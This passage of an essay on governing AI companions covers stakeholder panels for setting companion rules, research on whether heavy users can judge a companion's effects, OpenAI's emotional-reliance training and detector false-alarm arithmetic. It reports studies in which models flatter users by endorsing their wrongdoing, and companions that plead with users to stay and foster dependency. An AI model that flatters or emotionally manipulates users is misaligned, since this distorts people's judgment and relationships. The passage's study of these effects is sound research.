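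The Committee also accepts organisations of relatives who support children or people with intellectual disabilities, when those people want the support, but it expects the relatives to help them speak and take control of their own lives. Parents of teenage companion users fit this description fairly well. Bereaved parents don't, because the person they might have helped to speak has died. They have a separate claim, based on their own loss and on what they know about a death that no surviving user can describe. They should therefore have seats in their own right rather than as representatives of users.

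People who quit are the easiest to miss because they have no reason to form an organisation, but they may know the most about both sides. Some will have left because a companion harmed them, others because they got bored or made friends. A company could find them by writing to a random sample of people who have closed their accounts or stopped logging in, preferably through an independent body so that the company can't choose the friendliest ones.

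Non-users have a weaker claim to decide what other adults do in private, but some will become users later, and others live with heavy users. A few members chosen by lottery could represent them. These members would also be useful because neither the campaigners nor the professions had selected them.

Teenagers are the hardest case, because adults have good reasons to make the final decision but often forget to ask them anything. This happened even in a careful study, *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Eleven Character.AI users aged 13 to 21 donated 253 of their conversations. The researchers showed eight excerpts to parents and experts in developmental psychology, 26 people in all, including pilot interviews. They asked these adults what was beneficial, what was risky and what companies should do, but did not ask the young people to judge the conversations.

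Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark as high risk, while the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm. Parents wanted broader oversight, and experts mostly wanted to alert adults only in a crisis. The young people could have told both groups of adults things the excerpts left out, such as whether a dark remark was part of a story they were writing or described how they felt. Yu and colleagues set out to study adults, whom they considered shut out of decisions about companions, so it would be unfair to fault them for not consulting young people. But a company that relied on their findings alone would have young people's words without their explanation. Yu and colleagues also cite research in which 76% of children's reviews of parental-control apps gave one star, which suggests that safeguards can fare badly when adults design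 them without children.

### Public relations, unpaid work and capture

A company can use participation to avoid giving up power. Arnstein illustrated this with a 1968 French student poster that conjugated the verb "to participate", starting with "I participate" and ending with "they profit". A company that surveys a thousand people can advertise the survey even if it ignores the answers. Sloane, Moss and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). The best protection is for the company to commit, before it knows the results, to which decisions are open and what it will do if participants disagree with it.

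Taking part also requires work. Norwegian union members had an organisation that could bargain for working time and training. Companion users who answer surveys, write long forum posts and test new models are often unpaid, while the clinicians on the same committee may be attending as part of their jobs. Describing a suicide in the family to a committee is also hard. Paying everyone the same rate would deal with most of this, though members might be reluctant to offend the company if it paid them. Funding the payments through a levy on companion services, administered by a regulator, would be safer.

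Capture is the harder problem. The few very active accounts that wrote so much of the #keep4o protest would probably be the first to apply for a seat. Companies could capture a panel more quietly by choosing its members, controlling its data or deciding what it discusses. When Beltoft and colleagues tested their own proposal in a computer simulation, the constitution stayed stable even when half of the participating citizens acted in bad faith, as long as at least three-quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith.

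This is mildly reassuring about saboteurs, but the simulation assumes that most members mean well, which wouldn't be true of a captured panel. Sincerity isn't enough on a panel about companions either, since someone who loves a companion and someone who lost a child can both act in good faith and still push for a rule that is bad for everyone else. Limiting each group's share of the votes, setting fixed terms and choosing members by lot from qualified applicants would each help more than any test of motives.

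Another useful suggestion from Beltoft and colleagues is to keep the losing side's text in the document. They would mark a rule as contested if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, comes from a recognisable group of people and concerns values rather than facts. If heavy users were in the minority on every rule for three years, anyone could see that and ask whether the process had been rigged.

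### A procedure that could work

Suppose a legislature sets minimum safety rules for AI companions, covering children, suicidal crises and harm to other people. It then creates a 21-member panel to write the remaining rules for large services. The panel would decide the defaults for companion features, which of them adults may change, and how much notice users get before a major change. It would need 14 votes to pass a rule.

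| Group | Evidence role | Decision role |
|---|---|---|
| Current heavy users | Report benefits, harms and likely workarounds | 7 votes |
| People who quit | Explain why they left and what followed | 3 votes |
| Bereaved or harmed families | Describe harms that users can't report | 3 votes |
| Clinicians and researchers | Estimate how common benefits and harms are | 5 votes |
| Adults drawn by lot | Question witnesses | 3 votes |
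| Teenagers | Give evidence through a paid youth panel, which must get written answers | None |
| The company | Discloses data, costs and technical limits | No vote, but may suspend a feature for 60 days in an emergency |
| The legislature | Holds hearings | Sets the floor and can overrule the panel by law |
| Each adult user | Can report problems | Chooses settings within the rules |

No group could pass a rule alone. If all seven heavy users opposed a rule, it would need every other vote to pass, so they would have a lot of influence but not quite a veto. At least two of the ten current and former users should be young adults who used companions as minors. On Arnstein's ladder, this would be a partnership between users and professionals, with power delegated by the legislature.

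Imagine that users propose letting verified adults switch off the part of "Respect real-world ties" that stops a model from returning a declaration of love. Researchers would first report the evidence on whether people with affectionate AI companions withdraw from their friends, and on how often age checks fail. Users would comment on whether the researchers had measured the right things. The panel would then read real conversations, with permission from the people who had them, because people who agree on a principle may disagree about an example. The panel would discuss how much risk an informed adult may take only after these steps.

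The panel might allow the change after a two-week wait, with a check-in a month later. Members who voted against could attach their own version of the rule and state what evidence would change their minds. The company would have to apply the rule or convince an independent arbitrator that it couldn't. A year later the panel would review what had happened and vote again.

The procedure would be slow and companies update their models often, so the panel could not examine every update. It would have to set standards for updates instead, such as the notice period Hollis proposed. It also couldn't force a company to run an old model forever, though it could require a way to export a companion's memories before the company shuts the model down.

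In the United States, a panel created by law would face the same First Amendment challenge as a licensing agency. A company could set up a similar panel voluntarily, but if it could dissolve the panel after the first unwelcome vote, the arrangement would again be placation. The company would have to bind itself by contract for several years and let someone other than its executives appoint the members.

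## Can heavy users tell whether a companion helps them?

Suppose a man who lives alone has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year and tells a researcher that it helps him. He may mean that last night's conversation comforted him, that his life is better than it was a year ago, or that his life is better because of the companion. Each claim needs different evidence, and he can judge some of them better than others.

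Nobody knows better than a heavy user whether he felt comforted. He can also judge fairly well whether his life has improved, though he has to compare today with a memory, which a diary or an old friend might correct. It is much harder for him to tell whether the companion caused the improvement, because he can't see how the year would have gone without it. He may well have started using it when he was unusually lonely, and people at their loneliest tend to recover somewhat whatever they do. He may also have changed jobs or started sleeping better.

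Users can sometimes learn causes from experience. If a woman's bouts of panic pass within minutes when she can open her companion but last an hour when her phone is dead, she has run something close to an experiment. Such comparisons work for effects that are quick, large and repeated, but they work badly for slow ones, such as a gradual loss of interest in friends, and many of the harms that expert critics fear are slow.

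### Relief after a conversation

Experiments largely support what users say about comfort. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 points among the 54 people who talked to the companion, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a person. Both falls are about a quarter of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much scores vary. Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

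Participants also predicted how lonely they would feel afterwards. On a 100-point scale where higher numbers meant lonelier, those about to use the companion expected to end at 43.6 but ended at 34.5. People with little experience of companions therefore seem to underrate them, which supports heavy users who think outsiders dismiss companions too quickly. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the procedure, but the results held when those people were included.

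In another of their experiments, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. But a week is short compared with the relationships heavy users describe, and relief after each conversation, like the relief of a drink after work, is compatible with almost any long-term effect.

### Four weeks to a year

The best-known longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o, the model that the #keep4o movement later tried to save. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

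By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because every participant used it, and the researchers say that holidays or the season could have caused both. The random assignment of topics provides better evidence. After adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5).

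Critics most often quote the finding that participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even allowing for how they had started. But the researchers didn't assign how long each person used it. A participant whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for the same reason. The trial also included few heavy users of companions. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, the most talkative averaged under 28, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

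In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations that ordinary users had with ChatGPT, searching for signs such as affection, loneliness and requests for support. Most users rarely showed any, and a small group accounted for much of the emotional use. In a pop-up survey with 4,076 replies, the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode were slightly more likely than others to call it a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them.

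Phang and colleagues could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more affection towards it and sought more support from it, so users seem fairly accurate about the kind of relationship they have. But the researchers could not tell how the relationship had affected anyone, because ChatGPT's records don't show what else was happening in people's lives.

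Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer by varying the feature in dispute. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

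At first, people found the relationship-seeking models more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, participants grew more attached. They felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer models. Those who had talked to a relationship-seeking model also became keener to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points more than those who had talked to a cold one. Yet warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The estimated effect on loneliness and social connection was also close to zero.

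These results suggest that wanting a companion more is poor evidence of benefiting from it. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. The warm versions produced about one more case for every 23 people than the cold versions. But warmth did not entirely mislead participants, who rated the warm models no more helpful than the cold ones and reported less enjoyment as the novelty wore off. The researchers would have missed both facts if they had asked only how much people wanted to continue.

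An average effect of zero also can't show that a particular heavy user is wrong about their companion. It could mean that warmth did nothing for anyone, or that it helped some people and harmed as many others. Kirk and colleagues gave a companion to a cross-section of the British public, whereas heavy users such as Andrea, whom Hollis studied, had chosen theirs. A companion's purpose may also matter. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, students who spent six weeks using a companion built to promote wellness improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who didn't get the app.

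*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of the studies, but it is a survey rather than an experiment. It covered 1,182 Character.AI users who had chosen a companion for themselves, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Those who were still deeply engaged tended to have lower well-being, which the researchers attribute mainly to spending less time with people in person. The link is weak, since a person one standard deviation more engaged than average would be expected to score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being as a result of seeing fewer people.

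The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers measured late engagement, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey. A companion may have drawn some users away from their friends, while other users may have turned to one after losing touch with friends who moved away. Users might remember which happened first, so researchers would do well to ask them.

### Sycophancy and the user's judgment

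A companion can also change the judgment that researchers ask its user for, for example through sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel.

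In the most realistic experiment, described in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed some versions of the model to be sycophantic and others not to be. People who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects held across personalities and attitudes to AI, so they weren't confined to gullible people.

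Suppose a woman asks her companion whether she was right to miss her brother's wedding after an argument, and it tells her she was protecting her peace. She feels understood and says so in a survey. If her brother then stops calling, she may blame his stubbornness, since the companion has told her she did nothing wrong. She can still report reliably that the companion comforts her, but her account of how her life is going has become less reliable, and her high opinion of the companion comes partly from the same flattery.

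The experiment is limited as evidence about companions because each participant had only one conversation about one quarrel, and it measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. Some participants may have been in the right, and the researchers had only one side of each story. In a separate experiment, they used invented quarrels based on cases in which Reddit voters had found the writer at fault, and the effect on people's sense of being right was about twice as large. Sycophancy is therefore a reason to give less weight to a user's satisfaction with a companion's advice, particularly about other people, but a much weaker reason to doubt a user who says that a companion helps them get out of bed.

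### What users report about themselves

Heavy users don't all report the same thing. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that time spent with a chatbot did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, the size of a person's social circle and signs of problematic use were more closely linked to it. They sorted the users into several types, including people who used a companion heavily and had a full social life. A survey taken at one time can't show what caused these differences, but the findings are evidence against treating long hours as proof of harm.

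Most heavy users also seem to understand what they are talking to. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30 heavy users. Interviewees formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities, such as sentience. This weakens the suspicion that users report benefits only because they mistake the chatbot for a person, though they could still misjudge how it affects them, as people who understand slot machines can.

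The largest collection of users' own accounts comes from Reddit. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gathered 248,830 posts from seven communities about chatbots and companions, and used a language model to extract 8,207 descriptions of interactions with a companion. They then used the model to list the benefits and harms that each description implied, and to check for six signs of behavioural addiction, such as distress when away from the chatbot, failed attempts to quit and damage to other parts of life. This produced 11,245 statements of benefit and 10,852 of harm. People evidently describe many problems even on forums where many members are enthusiasts.

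The model detected disruption to daily life in 25% of the interactions where the companion acted as a coach, a higher share than for most other roles. Companions acting as romantic partners were more often associated with changes in mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). A rule that targeted only romance could therefore miss much of the disruption that users describe.

But the count of addiction signs is less alarming than it sounds. The most common sign was "mood modification", which includes using a companion to feel better, the main benefit users name. One user wrote that they were blushing and distracted at work after sending an AI boyfriend a photograph of a burrito. The model recorded two signs of addiction, though someone with a new human boyfriend might have shown the same signs. Agarwal and colleagues state that the signs are inferences from text, not diagnoses, and that Reddit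 may attract people with unusually good or bad experiences.

Posts by autistic users show more clearly what people can and can't learn from their own experience. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the first-person accounts among 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism, written on Reddit, X and Tumblr between January 2023 and September 2025. Many of the benefits were quick and easy to check. One person who was overwhelmed at a public swimming pool asked ChatGPT for help "and it HELPED". Others could not start any of their tasks, so they gave ChatGPT the whole jumble and got back a list in order of priority. Several valued a listener they could not offend or wear out, which also spared the people they loved.

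The harms mostly took longer to appear. One user relied on ChatGPT to rephrase messages until they could not send an email without it. They came to feel that algorithms were dealing with other people through them, and called this "the ultimate masking". Masking is the tiring effort many autistic people make to hide their traits. Some users warned that ChatGPT agrees too readily to be safe for self-diagnosis, and others gave it up because they objected to its effects on the environment and artists.

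Ma and colleagues didn't measure how common either experience was, and posts can't show whether ChatGPT caused what their writers describe. The person with the emails still provides important evidence, because they noticed a slow harm without a clinician's help. But they seem to have noticed it only after the habit had formed. If a researcher had asked a few months earlier, they would probably have said ChatGPT was helping them communicate.

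### Who is left to ask

Even if every user could judge their own case perfectly, a survey of current users could overstate how often a companion helps, because people who get nothing from it tend to leave. Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion. It helps 300 of them, and they all stay. It does nothing for the other 700, or makes them worse off, and 80% of them leave, so 140 remain. A researcher who surveys all 440 current users will find that the companion helped 68% of them, although it helped only 30% of those who started.

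Nobody in this example has lied or made a mistake, but a campaign or company would be wrong to use the 68% to predict what the companion would do for a new user. A survey of the 560 who left would be just as misleading in the other direction, because it would find that the companion had helped nobody.

The result depends heavily on how easy it is to leave. Suppose the companion pleads with people to stay, or holds years of memories they can't take with them, so that only 20% of the people who get no benefit from it manage to leave.

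| | 80% of those not helped leave | 20% of those not helped leave |
|---|---|---|
| People who start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Helped, and stay | 300 | 300 |
| Not helped, and leave | 560 | 140 |
| Not helped, but stay | 140 | 560 |
| All who stay | 440 | 860 |
| Share of those who stay whom the companion helped | 68% | 35% |

The product that is harder to leave keeps almost twice as many users. Their staying is weaker evidence that the companion helps them, though a company could present the higher number as a sign of the product's value. A regulator who knew only that a person was still using the companion, and guessed that it was helping, would usually be right in the 80% case and usually wrong in the 20% case.

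Real studies also lose participants. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 2,539 people enrolled and 981 finished. Zhang and colleagues could not resurvey 743 of their original 1,182 Character.AI users. Among those they reached, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and people who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued. Whether they used one mainly for companionship made no clear difference. App store reviews have a similar problem. In De Freitas and colleagues' analysis, Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars and the rest averaged 4.0, but lonely people who tried the app briefly and felt no better may not have written a review.

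Selection affects claims about users in general far more than any one user's claim about themselves. The 300 people in the example are right that the companion helps them, and a ban would take that help away, whatever share they are of everyone who started using it. A legislature considering a ban would have to weigh their loss against the harm to the others. If it were deciding only whether the company could advertise the companion as a cure for loneliness, the 30% would matter most.

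### When people want what they can get

Philosophers have a further reason for caution about satisfied users. People sometimes form a preference because they have few good options, and satisfying such an "adaptive preference" may be weak evidence that they benefit. Jon Elster named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a survey taken in India the year after the Bengal famine of 1943. Nearly half of the widowers complained of poor health, but hardly any of the widows did, although they were probably no healthier. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect very little.

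A companion user's satisfaction could be adaptive in the same way. Someone who has been bullied or ignored for years may stop hoping for friends, start talking to a companion and report that they have all the company they want. Some evidence suggests that many lonely people could do better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. However, the human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

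But people choose between a companion and the company they can actually get, not an ideal friend. Imagine a woman with a severe chronic illness who can rarely leave her house, sleeps at irregular hours and has lost touch with most of the people she knew. No one texts her every day. If the companion is the best option she has, she may be right to prefer it, and an official who takes it away because her preference is adaptive leaves her with only the worse options. It would be better to add an option, such as a befriending service that works at night. This would also produce better evidence, because if she still preferred the companion after trying the service for a few months, lack of choice would be a weaker explanation for her preference.

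The objection is stronger when the product has shaped the preference. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a single conversation with a relationship-seeking model had no clear effect on people's appetite for AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of conversations increased it. As Hayek argued, an acquired taste isn't suspect in itself. But people who acquire a taste for playing the piano usually enjoy it more as they improve, or at least benefit in some other way. In the trial, demand grew while enjoyment declined and health stayed the same. A heavy user who wants more time with a companion, enjoys it less and can't name anything it has improved has good reason to doubt that it is helping.

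### Tests that would make a user's judgment stronger evidence

A user who says a companion has improved their life may well be right, and there are ways to check this without overruling them. Their judgment would be stronger evidence if they still held it after taking a break from the companion, learning fully how it works, having an easy chance to leave, and letting some time pass.

Taking a break from a companion is the most direct way to test its effect, because it shows the user some of what their life is like without it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. The two-week group became less lonely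 than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone of average loneliness to the 46th percentile. They also saw more people in person, partly because some of them asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. They were still slightly less lonely two weeks after the break ended, but their general well-being didn't change.

Few of these people were companion users. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who couldn't bear to stop. The dropout rate was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), but the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. The trial therefore shows that a break can reveal an effect that isn't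 apparent during ordinary use, but it doesn't show what a break would reveal about an AI partner.

When the people who had stopped for two weeks wrote about their social lives, 42% of the answers reported little or no change. The average shift was a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small for most people to notice by themselves. But a heavy user who says that a companion transformed their life is claiming an effect many times larger, which ought to be obvious to them after a few weeks without it.

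A break has to last more than a few days, because someone who has just lost a daily companion will probably feel worse at first whether or not it was doing them good. Users would learn more from several alternating months with and without the companion, keeping a short diary throughout, than from one break. Doctors sometimes test a drug on a single patient this way. A gentler version would keep the companion and vary only its warmth. Any break should be voluntary, and a person who relies on a companion to get through suicidal nights should not attempt one without other support.

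Most heavy users already know that their companion is software. To be fully informed, they would also need to know that models tend to side with them, that the company may earn more if they stay, and how their own hours of use have changed over the year. A company could show users how a less agreeable model would have answered their account of a quarrel. This is close to Anthropic's endorsement test, except that the real user answers it. Some would still endorse their use, like the people Eom and colleagues interviewed who saw their own dependence and stayed, though knowing about a dependence doesn't make it easy to end.

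That is why the ease of leaving needs a separate test. A user should be able to cancel in a minute, without the companion pleading with them to stay, and take a copy of the conversations and memories. If users can leave this easily, their staying is better evidence that they value the companion, as the selection example suggests. Companies could make this possible at little cost, and a company that refuses weakens the evidence that users value its product.

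Early impressions can be too positive or too negative. Participants in Kirk's trial enjoyed the warm models less after a month and the cold ones more, and the autistic user who ended up unable to write an email had been pleased with ChatGPT at first. A user's opinion after a year is therefore worth more than their opinion after a week, provided the researcher has also found the people who quit. Asking users at both times is more reliable than asking them later to remember their first impressions.

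A company could apply most of these tests in one study. It would ask a random sample of new users how they were doing on their first day, after three months and after a year, and would include those who had closed their accounts. Partway through, it would offer to pay a randomly chosen half to stop using the companion for a month. With first-day answers, the study would not have to rely on users' memories of how they were doing when they started. Including people who had left would correct for selection, and the month off would help show what the companion had caused. The heavy users in the sample could then compare their own diaries with the results for everyone who started when they did.

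## Can outside experts tell what is good for companion users?

If heavy users can be wrong about what a companion does for them, a company might reasonably consult professionals. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it trained ChatGPT to respond differently to people who seemed too attached to it. The company published enough about the work to show how clinicians' opinions become a model's behaviour.

### How OpenAI taught ChatGPT about emotional reliance

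OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process. The company maps the ways a conversation could do harm, then measures these risks with tests, real conversations and user research. Outside mental health and safety experts review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then retrains the model and adjusts the product, and measures again to see whether the changes worked.

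OpenAI relies on detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and the replies the model should and shouldn't give. The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Whoever writes a taxonomy has a lot of influence, because OpenAI uses it both to train the model and to evaluate the results.

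OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians it had built. This network is separate from the company's small Expert Council. Each clinician consulted did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal replies to difficult messages, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, or giving general advice.

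In an example OpenAI published of what the model learned, a user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model replies that it is glad, but that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It also says that real people can surprise and challenge the user, who deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. That is a good question, but it comes after the advice, and the answer might be a stammer, a night shift or a violent husband.

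OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same percentage have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) puts the second group at roughly 1.2 million people.

OpenAI reported progress on three measures. In everyday use, replies that did not comply with its emotional reliance taxonomy became about 80% less common. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 complied with the taxonomy 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August version. OpenAI had built this test around cases its models were handling badly, and AI models graded the replies. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on a sample of 507 found that it gave 42% fewer undesirable replies.

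The clinicians' comparison is probably the best evidence of the three, because people made the judgments. But none of these measures shows that any user became less lonely or less dependent. The 80% and 97% figures measure how well the model follows OpenAI's own taxonomy, and if that taxonomy classes too much attachment as unhealthy, a model that follows it more closely will treat some users worse. In *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, the software developer Willison complained that OpenAI gives almost no detail about what such tests contain, so outsiders can't easily check them. OpenAI still runs the tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets stricter limits on emotional reliance for users under 18, but says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with anyone.

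In its 2025 account, OpenAI doesn't say that companion users wrote, rated or reviewed anything. Users' conversations supplied data, and some users may have answered researchers' questions, but OpenAI describes no role for them in deciding which attachments are unhealthy. Bentley and colleagues' project shows that a wider review is possible. Its developers asked the public to comment on their rules for judging chatbots' replies to suicidal users, and revised the rules after hearing from people who had experienced mental illness or suicidal thoughts, among others.

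### What agreement between clinicians shows

Clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time when they judged whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI reported this range for emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health conversations together, so the figure for emotional reliance alone isn't known.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because people can agree by luck. If two clinicians each approve 70% of replies at random, they will both approve 49% and both reject 9%, so they will agree on 58%. Suppose two real clinicians with the same approval rates agree on 74%. That is 16 points above luck out of a possible 42, which gives a chance-corrected score of 0.38 out of 1. If they each approved 85% of replies instead, luck alone would produce about 74% agreement, so the same 74% would score roughly zero.

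OpenAI didn't publish the approval rates, so outsiders can't correct its clinicians' agreement for chance, though the company calls their reliability "fair". The correction can be large. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, the AI grader and human experts agreed on whether replies were harmful in 78 to 87% of cases, but the chance-corrected scores were only 0.33 to 0.39.

Clinicians with the same professional training can make the same mistakes, so even perfect agreement would show that they apply a similar standard, not that they are right. OpenAI's clinicians graded replies, and OpenAI doesn't report tracking whether people who received such replies called a friend, felt insulted or moved to another app.

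In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied why clinicians disagree. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error.

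The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply set out the limits of what an AI can do. One gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the more lenient one gave a 4.

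In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One put avoiding harm first, and another worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat and never try again. The strictest rater thought a chatbot could not know a user's culture or circumstances and should admit it. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. If a company says clinicians approved its companion rules, it matters a good deal which clinicians it asked.

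Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, and emotional reliance was not among the risks they considered. Scores of this kind also fall when the items rated are similar in quality, and the replies from several leading models may well have been. Still, the disagreement over boundaries closely resembles the one over companions. Both concern what place an AI should have in someone's life, which a longer training session would not have settled.

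### Rare problems and false alarms

A company has to find the right people before it can intervene. A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, have an unhealthy attachment. Its detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Unhealthy attachment | No unhealthy attachment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
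| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in eight of the people the detector flags has an unhealthy attachment, even though the detector sounds excellent. The other seven are false alarms, because there are so many people without an unhealthy attachment that 1% of them outnumber everyone who has one. OpenAI uses the example of a rare disease to make the same point, and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the conversations that matter.

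OpenAI didn't publish its detector's error rates, but the invented detector is probably cruder. One that wrongly flagged 1% of users would have produced an estimate of heightened attachment above 1%, unless OpenAI had corrected for the errors. Even if the invented detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users, about 41% of the people it flagged would not have the problem.

Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on what is done after someone is flagged. The table shows seven people wrongly flagged for each one correctly flagged, so an intervention does more good than harm only if it helps each correctly flagged person more than seven times as much as it harms each wrongly flagged one. Asking whether the user is safe tonight easily meets that standard if it sometimes prevents a suicide, but a lecture on the value of friendship might not. Switching the user to a different model mid-conversation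 is more harmful still, since some heavy users experience it as a punishment.

The false alarms would also fall mostly on affectionate people, because the detector looks for affection. Suppose 20,000 of the million are contented heavy users with jobs, friends and a companion they love. If nearly all the false alarms fell on them, the detector would flag about half of them. People who use ChatGPT like a search engine would rarely see an intervention, so they might struggle to understand the complaints.

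This is a reason to begin with a mild response that the user can correct. If the model asks whether the user has been seeing other people lately, someone wrongly flagged can say yes and carry on. Some people with a serious problem would also say yes, so asking works better for attachment than for a suspected suicide plan, where a company has good reason to accept more false alarms.

### Why outsiders misjudge lives they don't lead

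Experts can tell what is good for companion users only if they know what to look for. Research on disability gives some reason to doubt that they do, because outsiders often think a life unlike their own is worse than it is.

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outside observers would have thought their daily lives undesirable. Albrecht and Devlieger attributed this to a balance of body, mind and spirit and to good relationships with other people. The paradox is that outsiders expect too little of these people's lives. It doesn't imply that disability is harmless, since nearly half of those respondents did not rate their quality of life as good or excellent.

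Outsiders' expectations of a life can differ widely from the reports of people living it. *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994) compared 153 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors with 128 people who had survived severe spinal cord injuries. Only 18% of the staff imagined that they would be glad to be alive after such an injury, and only 17% expected an average or better quality of life. Another question found that 22% would have wanted nothing done to keep them alive. Among the survivors, 92% were glad to be alive and 86% reported an average or better quality of life.

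Selection could explain some of this gap, since people who died early or found life unbearable may be missing from the survivors. But a great many people would have to be missing to explain a difference of 74 percentage points. The staff were also predicting their own reactions, which might have differed from the survivors', though hardly by that much.

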